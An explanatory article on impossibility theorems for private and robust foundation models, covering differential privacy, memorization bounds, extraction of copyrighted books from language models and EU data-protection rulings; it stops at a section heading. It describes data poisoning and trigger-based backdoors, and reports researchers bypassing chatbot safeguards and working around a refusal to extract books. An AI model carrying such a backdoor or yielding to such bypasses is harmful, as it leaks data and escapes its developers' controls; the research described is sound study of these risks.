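# Impossibility results for the security and privacy of foundation models

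## The claim and the terms it uses

Impossibility results for foundation models are theorems that give a minimum error for any training method of a stated kind that also keeps the training data private or withstands people who tamper with that data. A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on a very large and varied body of data and then used as the base for many applications. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), written by a group of over a hundred people assembled at Stanford University, introduced the term. The group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and others have to build on it. One of their examples is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

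In pretraining, the developer collects and cleans text and has the model predict missing or following words, a task that needs no human labels. In adaptation, someone fits the model to a particular job, either by training it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning) or by giving it written instructions (a prompt), and often adds filters and rules around it. Downstream use is whatever people then do with the result, including things the original developer never foresaw. Different organisations may handle different stages. In practice, the stages overlap and repeat (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Many applications start from the same few models, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that a defect in one of these models passes to everything built on it. A privacy leak or hidden weakness that enters in pretraining therefore matters more than it would in a single-purpose model.

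### The argument of 2022

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, argued that such defects are unavoidable. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.) The seven authors, five of them at the Swiss university EPFL, held that no foundation model can be highly accurate, private towards the people in its data and robust to malicious data all at once. Their argument runs as follows:

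1. High accuracy needs very large models and very large amounts of data.
2. Only ordinary users write that much text, so the data must come from them.
3. Users differ greatly in what they write, and each one supplies very little compared with the size of the model.
4. Some of the text is sensitive, and fake accounts produce some of it.
5. Training repeatedly averages contributions from users. Published lower bounds show that no averaging method can promise a small error when contributions have many coordinates and vary widely, if the method must also protect each contributor or withstand malicious ones.
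6. A foundation model that is highly accurate, secure and private is therefore out of reach.

Only the lower bounds in step 5 are theorems. The need for size and for user data is an observation about models up to 2022, and the last step is an inference from averaging to training a whole language model. An algorithm that could solve every learning problem securely could also average securely, so the limits on averaging apply to learning in general. But a particular kind of model might escape them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede this in a footnote, adding only that they see no clear reason why transformers, the design behind today's language models, would be a drastic exception.

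The conclusion is also more conditional than the word "impossible" suggests. According to the paper's summary, "security demands a drastic reduction of performance". A developer could train a smaller model on vetted text, and the argument does not imply that this model must leak secrets or be vulnerable to sabotage. The authors object that it would be much less capable, and that developers who compete on capability will not build it.

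### Four features of the training data

The claim depends mostly on four features of language data that El-Mhamdi and colleagues name. The figures below are their 2022 estimates. In their 2023 revision, they still assume a model with 10¹² parameters.

The paper argues that users write the training data. The English Wikipedia holds about 4 billion words, and the world's 10⁸ or so books, at 10⁵ words each, hold 10¹³. A billion people who each type 300 words a day, about a page, write 10¹⁵ words in a decade, a hundred times as much as all the books. The paper also calls this a million times the English Wikipedia, but its own numbers give about 270,000. It then cites the training data of PaLM, a Google language model, which was 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia. The PaLM percentages are the better evidence, since the word counts measure how much people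 write, not how much text a model needs. The paper describes the online text in use as "barely filtered", which was too harsh by 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds that the data come from across the internet, but also that teams often use sophisticated filters against harmful and duplicate content, and that curation can reduce privacy violations.

The models have very many dimensions, since each parameter is one dimension of the space that training searches for a good model. The authors use 10¹² as the working figure. They expected models to keep growing, partly because performance had kept improving with size and partly because of an argument in the style of Alan Turing that if only 1% of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses are essential to conversation, a conversing machine needs 10¹³ parameters. The analogy is loose, since a synapse is not a parameter and the 1% is a guess.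 The authors also cite theoretical work in which accuracy may require memorization, the retention of details specific to single training examples.

Users disagree, and collecting more data would not change that. Asked to complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is", some people write Federer, others Djokovic or Nadal. The paper calls this fundamental heterogeneity, and contrasts it with image classification, where most people give a picture the same label. Heterogeneity harms privacy because a person's writing style often identifies them, and it harms security because a malicious contributor is hard to pick out among honest people who differ so much. The paper reports proofs that training can withstand a malicious minority when honest users' data are similar and plentiful.

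Finally, each user supplies little text, and that text is unrepresentative. Someone who types 300 words a day produces about 10⁶ words in a decade, a millionth of the number of parameters. Suppose a user's contributions scatter around their true average with a spread of σ in each of d dimensions. The average of n contributions then typically lies σ√(d/n) from the true average, which is 1,000σ when d = 10¹² and n = 10⁶. So two users with identical habits would still give the training algorithm very different data. The heavy-tailed distribution of language makes this worse, because most ways of continuing a sentence are rare and a small sample misses nearly all of them.

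### What the revision changed

The May 2023 revision, now with eight authors, followed the arrival of ChatGPT. It replaced "foundation models" with "large AI models" and merged the two kinds of variation between users, reducing the four features to three. It kept the two theorems on averaging unchanged but dropped a separate bound on targeted poisoning and the footnote on transformers. The loss of the footnote is a pity, since it was the frankest remark on the step from theorem to practice. The revised abstract refers to "arbitrarily accurate" models and "strong security guarantees", which is closer to what a lower bound can support than the first abstract's less qualified references to secure and private models.

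The revision also asks regulators to presume that large AI models break the law, for instance on data protection, until their developers show otherwise, and to require certification by independent agencies before sale. Both versions call for a moratorium on large-scale deployment and commercialization, and the 2022 version also includes development.

### How to read a lower bound

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm in a stated class can have an error or resource use below a given value under stated assumptions. For example, any method that sorts a list of 1,000 different items by comparing them in pairs provably needs at least 8,530 comparisons on some lists. Other lists can take fewer, and a simple method can sort a list that is already in order with 999 comparisons. The bound also doesn't apply to methods outside the class, such as one that sorts numbers by their digits and makes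 no comparisons.

The same details determine how much the averaging theorems prove. The theorem on poisoning covers every averaging method, and the theorem on privacy covers every method that satisfies differential privacy (defined below), so a cleverer algorithm of the same class cannot avoid either limit. But both are worst-case theorems. They show that each method has a large error on some set of contributions, not that the error is nearly as large on typical data. In sorting, typical data are nearly as bad as the worst case, since a randomly shuffled list takes almost as much work to sort as the worst one. For other problems, the bad cases are rare.

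Both theorems measure error as the squared distance between the average that a method returns and the true average. People who use a language model care about wrong answers, and connecting those to squared distance takes a further argument. Many bounds also use the symbol Ω, which leaves out the value of a constant. "Ω(d/N)" means "at least some fixed multiple of d/N", and the multiple could be 10 or 0.001, so nobody can calculate a real model's error just by inserting its size.

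A worst-case lower bound thus shows that a method cannot guarantee a small error, though the method may still have a small error on the data someone actually has. Security researchers have good reason to care about guarantees, because attackers look for the bad cases. But an attacker controls only their own contributions, and the worst case in a theorem may also require an unlucky pattern in the honest users' data. In privacy results, the method must meet its privacy guarantee on every dataset, and the lower bound shows that it cannot also guarantee accuracy on all of them.

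### Differential privacy and its unit

Differential privacy is the definition of privacy behind the first averaging theorem. Let M be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, x the data of all users, and x₋ₙ the same data without user n. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every x, every user n and every set S of possible results,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x₋ₙ) ∈ S] + δ.

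The usual definition also requires the same inequality with x and x₋ₙ exchanged. One person's data can then change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small slack δ. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy.

Suppose a model trained without anything Ana has written would, by luck, complete "Ana lives at" with her real address in 1 training run out of 100. If the developer includes her messages and trains with ε = 1, that chance can rise to at most 2.7 in 100, plus δ. With ε = 3, the limit is 20 in 100, plus δ. With ε = 14, the value that El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote for Apple's iOS 10 as an example of bad practice, the chance could grow by a factor of about 1.2 million, so the definition no longer limits it. The 2023 revision calls for values of ε much smaller than 1. The slack, δ, must also be tiny. An algorithm that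 picks one of N users at random and publishes that person's whole file satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, so with a billion users δ should be far below one in a billion.

Algorithms usually meet the definition by adding random noise. To publish how many users typed a certain phrase, a developer can add noise with a typical size of about 1.4 for ε = 1, or 14 for the stricter setting ε = 0.1. Either amount is negligible in a count of 40,000, but noise of 14 makes a count of 40 unreliable. Stricter privacy therefore reduces accuracy, and information that few people share is lost first.

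The guarantee also depends on the privacy unit, which is the amount of data the definition treats as removed. It can be a text sequence (the stretch of text that training handles as one example), a document, or everything one user contributed. The same ε gives a much weaker guarantee for a sequence than for a user. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a person who repeats a secret in five emails under a guarantee of ε = 3 for each piece of data. By the simplest calculation, the factor for the secret is e¹⁵, or over 3 million. They acknowledge that sharper accounting can improve on this, though the guarantee still degrades quickly. They therefore insist on the user as the unit, and their privacy theorem assumes it. Even this doesn't fully protect a user, because a parent may write about a child's illness, and removing all the child's own data would not remove the parent's emails.

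### Poisoning, backdoors and manipulated inputs

Claims about security depend on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see, change and compute. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) sorts attacks partly by which data the attacker can alter. An attacker who can alter only the inputs to a trained model can mislead it with a manipulated input ("evasion"), while one who can alter the training data can poison the model itself. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) separates attackers who know a model's parameters and training data ("white-box") from those who have only limited access to the model ("black-box").

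Poisoning means placing harmful data in a training set in order to change the model. According to *Truth Serum* (2022), some attackers want to make the model useless, and others want it to go wrong on a few chosen examples. A third aim is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger known only to the attacker (*Trustworthy AI*, 2021). For example, a moderation filter with a backdoor might work perfectly except that it passes any message containing a certain odd phrase. The company that trains the model could also plant a backdoor directly, without poisoning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, outsiders could need exponentially many queries to expose such a backdoor. Attackers can also use poisoning to extract other people's data, as in the attack that *Truth Serum* develops, so privacy and security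 overlap more than their definitions suggest.

In the poisoning theorem's threat model, f of the N users may send anything they like and the rest are honest. The algorithm must estimate the honest users' average without knowing which users are honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also assume that a developer can trace each piece of data to the user who supplied it, and that one forged item discredits everything else from that user. They regard untraceable data as highly untrustworthy. They think this threat model is too favorable to developers, because honest users also write hate speech and misinformation, and an algorithm that reproduced the honest average perfectly would reproduce those too.

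Robustness here means keeping the error small despite poisoned training data. It does not cover manipulated inputs, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its standing instructions (an example added in 2023). Such an attack leaves the training data unchanged, so neither of the two averaging theorems applies to it.

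## Why accurate models keep details of individual examples

The two averaging theorems concern one repeated step of training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite supporting theory about the finished model. It shows that, on some kinds of data, a model can't come close to the best possible accuracy unless it retains details of individual training examples. If language is that kind of data, engineers can't remove memorization without losing some accuracy.

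By 2019, results in practice had made it hard to hold the view, usually taught in machine-learning courses, that memorizing is the opposite of learning. Image classifiers typically fitted 95–100% of their training examples even when they got only 50–80% of new images right. The same training algorithms could also fit over 90% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after researchers replaced all the labels with random ones. Random labels have no pattern, so the classifiers must have memorized them.

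### The long-tail argument

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proposes an explanation that treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, divide into species, and each species divides further by angle, distance and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a "long tail". A learner usually can't predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it, and many subpopulations appear exactly once in a dataset. The argument depends on these single examples, called singletons.

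Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1 in n, and these are worth remembering because questions about those subpopulations will keep coming up. Others come from subpopulations so rare that the learner will almost certainly never see them again. The learner has seen only one example in either case, so it can't tell the two kinds apart and has to remember both to benefit from the useful ones.

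Suppose a learner gets 1,000 photographs and must answer a yes-or-no question about each new one. Half of all photographs come from common subpopulations, which the learner masters completely. A quarter come from 250 "atypical" subpopulations, each making up 1 in 1,000 photographs, and the last quarter come from 250,000 "outlier" subpopulations, each making up 1 in a million. All photographs in a subpopulation have the same answer, but knowing about other subpopulations doesn't help the learner guess it. On average, 92 atypical subpopulations and 250 outlier subpopulations will appear exactly once among the learner's 1,000 photographs.

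A learner that remembers all 342 singletons errs on about 17.1% of new photographs, all from subpopulations it has never seen. A learner that ignores the singletons and guesses errs on about 21.7%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 92 atypical subpopulations, since forgetting the 250 outliers raises the error rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. The learner could forget the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy if it could distinguish them from the other singletons.

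Feldman's theorem makes this general. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · E[number of singletons the model gets wrong],

where τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the data. In the example, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. The paper's own illustration uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and each one the model gets wrong costs about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit its singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

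Feldman defines a model's memorization of an example's label as the probability that the model gives that label when trained with the example, minus the probability when trained without it. Differential privacy limits this difference. If a model trained without the example would give the right label 10% of the time, then adding the example under a privacy budget of ε = 1 can raise that to at most 27%, plus the slack δ. A private learner therefore gets most of its hard-to-predict singletons wrong, and the theorem quantifies the added error. This error falls mainly on rare groups, since common ones have plenty of other examples. Image classifiers from 2017 fit the prediction. On photographs of house numbers, privately trained models reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same models without privacy. On the more uniform handwritten digits of MNIST, the gap was smaller, at 98% against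 99.2%.

Applying this result to language models requires care for two reasons. First, in the simplest version of the model, the learner can judge how rare a subpopulation is only from how often it has appeared, whereas real text contains other clues. A reader can tell that a stranger's phone number is unlikely to help with any other sentence, and a learner that could also tell this would not need to memorize the number. Second, the theorem covers only labels. A classifier that has memorized the label "heron" for an odd picture has not necessarily stored the picture.

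### A test on image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real classifiers behave as the argument predicts. They trained many models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given example with those trained without it. This avoided retraining without each example in turn, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

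About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of examples at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorized examples, which included mislabelled and unusual pictures, therefore contributed somewhat more to accuracy than average ones. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, which has little variety and many examples per digit.

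The argument also implies that a single memorized example should sometimes determine a model's output on a particular new one. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images in ImageNet. The pairs included 1,462 different test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, the model's output depended strongly on just one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked clearly similar.

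These results support the mechanism, but the effect is modest. About 3% of the test images depend strongly on a single training example, although this count leaves out weaker influences. The experiments also predate today's language models and, like the theory they test, deal with labels.

### A theorem about whole examples

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved something stronger. Feldman is one of the five authors. They constructed prediction tasks in which every sufficiently accurate learner must store a large part of its training examples, including details that are useless for the task. The central statement is

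I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd).

X is the training dataset, which has n examples of up to d bits each. M is the trained model. P is the true distribution of the examples, which contains everything there is to know about the general pattern. The learner starts with no information about P except the family of possible tasks from which this one was drawn at random.

The conditional mutual information I(X; M | P) measures, in bits, how much seeing the model M reduces uncertainty about the data X for an observer who already knows P perfectly. Since this observer already knows the general pattern, anything they learn from the model is specific to the sample, such as noise or irrelevant features. The bound Ω(nd) means that this irrelevant information grows at least in proportion to the size of the whole dataset. The theorem applies to any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible,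 whatever its algorithm or type of model.

The version closest to language modelling is a next-symbol task. There are as many subpopulations as examples, and each has its own reference string of d random bits. Each example is made by picking a subpopulation, cutting its string off at a random point and flipping each bit with some small probability. A training example contains the subpopulation's number, the noisy beginning of the string and the next bit, which is also noisy. At test time, the learner gets a fresh noisy beginning from some subpopulation and must predict the next bit.

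When a learner has seen only one example from a subpopulation, it has to keep every bit of that example, because the test string may stop anywhere and any bit might be the answer. Some of these bits are wrong because of the noise, but the learner has no other example to compare them with, so it keeps the errors too. An observer who knows the reference strings can therefore learn from the model which bits were flipped in the training example, and this is the irrelevant information that the theorem counts.

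With 1,000 examples, strings of 1,000 bits and a 5% chance of flipping each bit, about 368 examples are singletons, and they contain about 184,000 bits. A learner with the lowest possible error must store essentially all of these bits. The formula that Brown and colleagues prove implies that the learner stores at least 43,000 bits of irrelevant information.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the learner's error rises above the best possible. The guaranteed amount is about 32,000 bits when the error is 0.1 percentage points above the optimum, under 4,000 at 0.5 points, and nothing at 1 point. Even at 1 point, the model must hold well over 100,000 bits about its singletons, but the proof no longer shows that any of those bits are irrelevant. The true requirement may be higher than the proof establishes. Still, the proof requires a learner very close to optimal, and it is unclear whether any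 real language model meets an equivalent condition.

The proof also assumes that subpopulations are independent, so that knowing one reference string gives no information about the others. This is far from true of language, where rare topics share grammar, vocabulary and much of their background with common ones. Brown and colleagues call the assumption a significant simplification. They conjecture that weaker results hold without it, as long as examples mix useful with useless information and the learner can't tell which is which.

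The guarantee also depends on the size of the dataset. Brown and colleagues set the number of examples equal to the number of subpopulations, N. With twice as many examples, only about 14% of the examples are singletons. Once the number of examples well exceeds N log N, almost none are, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The information a model stores is not necessarily recoverable in practice. Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could deduce. For example, a cryptographic hash of a random 100-bit password contains nearly all the information in the password, since almost certainly no other password matches it, but finding the password takes around 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. Ordinary training is not designed to hide information in this way. Brown and colleagues make no general claim about attackers with realistic resources, but they report that simple attacks on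 small classifiers, trained on synthetic data from a related task, recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

### How the requirement changes with more data

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) examines learners that have several examples of the same kind. In the paper's main task, the learner sees n points from one cluster in d dimensions and must distinguish new points in that cluster from background noise. Two points from the cluster are only weakly similar, and the similarity is spread over all d coordinates.

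In the proof, the model's only information about a new point comes from the training data. Because the new point is only weakly correlated with that data, the model's information about the point is at most a small fraction ρ of its information about the data. Accurate classification requires a fixed amount of information about the new point, so the model must hold about 1/ρ times that amount about the training data. Some of this is legitimate information about the cluster's true centre, but most of it remains after that part is subtracted. In this task ρ is about n/d, so the learner must memorize on the order of d/n bits.

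With d = 1,000,000 and one example, the bound is roughly a million bits, ignoring constants. With 100 examples, it is 10,000 bits in total, or 100 per example. Averaging the examples cancels noise, so the learner needs fewer coordinates. Simple algorithms achieve the bound up to logarithmic factors as long as n is below about √d. In a version with yes-or-no coordinates, almost no memorization is necessary once n exceeds √d log d. In the clustering task of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls faster, with each further example reducing it to about a quarter of its previous value.

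More data therefore helps when it brings more examples of the same things. If it mostly brings new rare things, the total information the model must keep can stay high. Feldman and colleagues show this for a mixture of k clusters with about log k examples each. Almost no cluster then has only one example, so the 2021 bound becomes trivial, yet the model must still keep on the order of nd bits, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors make a large difference. With a million clusters of about 14 examples each, the model must keep about d/14 bits per cluster, while the cluster's examples contain 14d bits, so it keeps around half a percent of the data.

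Language models can't keep much more than that anyway. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 16 bits per parameter, the model can store at most about 0.07 bits per training token, and its usable capacity is smaller. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings and estimated that they could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give Llama 3.1 70B under 0.02 bits per token. The model therefore can't hold a fixed, sizeable fraction of its training data. Either web text is unlike the tasks in the 2021 theorem, or current models are some way from the best accuracy their data allow, and probably both are true.

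### Extracting books

Researchers can measure some of what models retain. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half at random and the rest deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

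They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens. To check the threshold, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations came near it.

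Most models had memorized very little of most books. Passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, the notable exception, covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and 43% of the book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. Given only the first few words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book. Yet on average it had memorized only about 0.6% of passages in Books3. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, the figure was below 0.4%, even counting every passage the model would reproduce at least 1% of the time.

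Cooper and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds and warn against generalizing from 200 books. The amount found also depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Commercial chatbots are harder to study because outsiders can't see the probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked for more. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered in one run per model.

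| Model | Share of the book recovered | Researchers bypassed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced three other books almost completely, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training. Ahmed and colleagues stress that the table does not rank the models, since they tuned the settings separately for each one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and it yielded more text when they started afresh at each chapter. Its low figure is therefore weak evidence that it had memorized less. Cost also limited the study. The run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120, compared with $2.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

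### Required memorization or repeated text

These results do little to confirm the theorems, because the two mostly concern different things. The theorems are about examples that a learner has seen once or a few times, whereas quotations and copies of *Harry Potter* are all over the internet. Predicting such a common text correctly is part of knowing the general pattern P, so much of what the model stores about it would not count towards I(X; M | P).

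Repetition appears to be a large part of the cause. Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorized the same passages of *Beloved*, all famous quotations with many copies online. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete widely quoted lines that appear in one. The Llama models memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, which was in their training data but is quoted much less.

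Training choices also affect how much a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorized about 4% and 6%. This suggests that a model can be accurate without memorizing most of the book, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because outsiders don't know how often the book appeared in each company's training data, or whether the full text did.

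Extraction can also miss the kind of memorization that the theorems require. A model might hold a few dozen bits about a message it saw once, which is enough to improve a prediction slightly but far too little to reproduce 50 tokens exactly. So the failure to extract rare text doesn't refute the theorems either. There is some direct evidence that language models memorize rare personal details, though less than there is for books. Feldman and colleagues cite an attack on the version of ChatGPT in use in 2023. The attack recovered text that included personal addresses, and the researchers who ran it estimated that at least 0.852% of the training data was extractable.

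I think the theorems establish a real mechanism for memorization, but that the most striking measurements are largely the result of duplicated training data, which developers can reduce. We don't yet know how much a language model would still memorize without the duplicates, or how much that memorization improves its accuracy.

### Whether a model contains personal data

European data protection law applies to personal data, so it matters whether a trained model contains any. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data because they hold only numerical relations between fragments of words. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, held in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must instead decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

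A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

This standard is closer to what the extraction experiments measure than to what the theorems prove. Information that no realistic attacker could recover would not by itself make a model personal data, even if a theorem proves that the model stores many bits of it. But a developer can't conclude from one failed attack that information is unrecoverable, as the results for *Beloved* and GPT-4.1 show. Filters on a chatbot's answers may help against extraction through queries, but they don't prevent extraction from the model itself, a risk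 that matters most when anyone can download the model.

The law doesn't apply to later use of an anonymous model if that use involves no personal data, even if the model was trained unlawfully. If the model isn't anonymous, authorities can order corrective measures, up to erasing the model. Deleting one person's data from a finished model is much harder than deleting a file.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a German copyright ruling against OpenAI, under appeal when they wrote, which found that memorized works inside a model can be infringing copies. The court treated a model's parameters as able to contain a text, though its ruling doesn't settle what counts as personal data.

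The Board's opinion makes the developer responsible for documentation. If the documents don't support a claim of anonymity, an authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability. This is weaker than the presumption of illegality that El-Mhamdi and colleagues asked for in 2023.

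## Training as averaging, and what privacy costs in high dimension

A developer who wants a model to count as anonymous could train it with differential privacy, which would make it somewhat less accurate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a theorem about averages to estimate how much accuracy is lost, so their argument depends on how closely training a language model resembles computing an average.

### How training uses averages

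Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when a model predicts badly. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, the 2023 revision of their 2022 paper, write the loss as a sum over N users:

Loss(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_N(θ).

Here θ is the list of the model's d parameters, and Lₙ(θ) measures how badly the model predicts user n's text. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the gradient of the whole loss is N times the average of the N users' gradients. A training step subtracts a small multiple of this average from θ, and training consists of many such steps.

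In one textbook problem, least squares, learning is nothing but averaging. Each user has a vector xₙ, and Lₙ(θ) is half the squared distance between θ and xₙ. The best θ is then the average x̄ of the users' vectors. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, use the fact that any other θ has a loss that exceeds the minimum by exactly

(N/2) · ‖θ − x̄‖².

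For example, if three users hold the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3, and θ = 3 gives the lowest loss, 7. Choosing θ = 4 gives a loss of 8.5. The excess of 1.5 is 3/2 times the squared distance between 4 and the average. Any limit on the accuracy of a private average therefore also limits private learning in this problem.

### From averages to language models

Least squares is only one learning problem, so a limit on it applies to algorithms that must handle every learning problem, but not necessarily to an algorithm that only has to model language. For example, if only ten of a model's trillion parameters affected its predictions, a private algorithm would only have to average ten numbers per user, even though the model has a trillion dimensions.

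The bound doesn't automatically apply to each training step either. If a developer publishes only the final model, differential privacy restricts only what that model reveals, so the intermediate averages need not be private on their own. Training can also work with inaccurate averages. Developers normally estimate each gradient from a small random batch of data, and the errors partly cancel over many steps.

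El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that secure training "seems at least as hard as" secure averaging, but they don't claim to have proved it. For robustness, they cite a theorem that averaging is equivalent to learning from differing users. For privacy, they call the hardness of averaging only "an evidence" that learning is hard. Like their 2022 footnote about transformers, this is a fair presumption if one knows nothing about the gradients of such models. Researchers have since measured some of those gradients and found mixed support for the presumption.

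### The bound

Suppose each of N users holds a vector of d numbers whose length is at most Δ. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, for every (ε, δ)-differentially private averaging method there is some set of vectors on which the expected squared error is at least

Ω( σ(ε,δ) · d · Δ² / (N² · (log 2d)⁴) ).

The error grows with the number of dimensions and with the size of the largest contribution the method has to allow for. It falls with the square of the number of users, since each person's share of the average shrinks and becomes easier to hide. The theorem is an adaptation of a result by Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, who define

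σ(ε,δ) = (0.5√ε + √(2 log(1/δ))) / ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², σ is about 7.9. With the stricter ε = 0.1, it is about 76.

The adaptation needs two corrections. Kattis and Nikolov bound the distance between the private average and the true one, so squaring their bound should square σ as well. The formula also needs an upper limit, because a method that ignores the data and always answers zero is perfectly private and its squared error is never more than Δ². No valid lower bound can exceed Δ², but the formula does when d is large enough for a given N. Kattis and Nikolov avoid this problem by stating their theorem only for errors well below Δ.

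### Why accurate averages expose people

The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated copies. A publisher gives each buyer a copy with a different pattern of hidden marks. The patterns are chosen so that if several buyers combine their copies into a new one, the publisher can still identify at least one of them. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan applied the idea to averages in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013), with people's data in place of the marks and the published average in place of the pirated copy.

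A simplified version shows where the formula comes from. Suppose N people each answer d yes-or-no questions at random, coded as +1 and −1, and someone publishes the average answer to each question. To find out whether Ana took part, an attacker who knows her answers multiplies each published average by her answer to that question and adds up the results. If she didn't take part, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If she did, her answers are included in the averages and add 1/N per question, so the total is about d/N.

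With 100 people and a million questions, a participant scores about 10,000, while an outsider scores zero, give or take 100. To hide the participants, the publisher can add noise to the averages. Noise of size s in each average shifts the score by about s√d, or 1,000s, so hiding a score of 10,000 takes noise of about 10. Noise that large makes the results useless, because the true averages lie between −1 and 1. With 100,000 people, a participant scores about 10, and noise of 0.01 is enough to hide it.

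The necessary noise is thus about √d/N per question, so its squared size summed over all d questions is about d²/N². A vector of d answers of ±1 has length Δ = √d, so this equals dΔ²/N², which is the bound without σ and the logarithm.

This sketch covers only methods that add noise, and a cleverer method could defeat the attack on such data. When all answers are coin flips, the true averages are close to zero, so a publisher could answer zero to everything and be nearly right without looking at the data. Fingerprinting codes prevent this by giving each question its own random bias, so that nobody can guess the averages. They come with a tracing procedure that will almost certainly accuse at least one participant if the published averages are accurate on the whole, and will almost never accuse any given person whose data the publisher did not use.

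These guarantees conflict with differential privacy. If the procedure usually accuses at least one of N participants, then some participant is accused with probability at least on the order of 1/N. The guarantees require this probability to fall to almost zero when that person's data are removed. But under differential privacy with ε = 1, removing one person's data can reduce the probability by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7, apart from the slack δ, which is far below 1/N. So no method can be both accurate and private on these data.

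Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, sharpened the result by copying each record k times. A method that protects one record still gives some protection to k identical ones, for k up to about log(1/δ)/ε. The fingerprinting argument therefore also works on N/k people with k copies each, and having fewer people makes private averaging harder. Their theorem is that an average error of α per question requires

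N ≥ Ω( √(d log(1/δ)) / (αε) ).

The result holds for α up to 0.1 and for a wide range of δ below 1/N. The error is an average over the questions, so a few difficult ones can't be responsible for the result.

### The matching method

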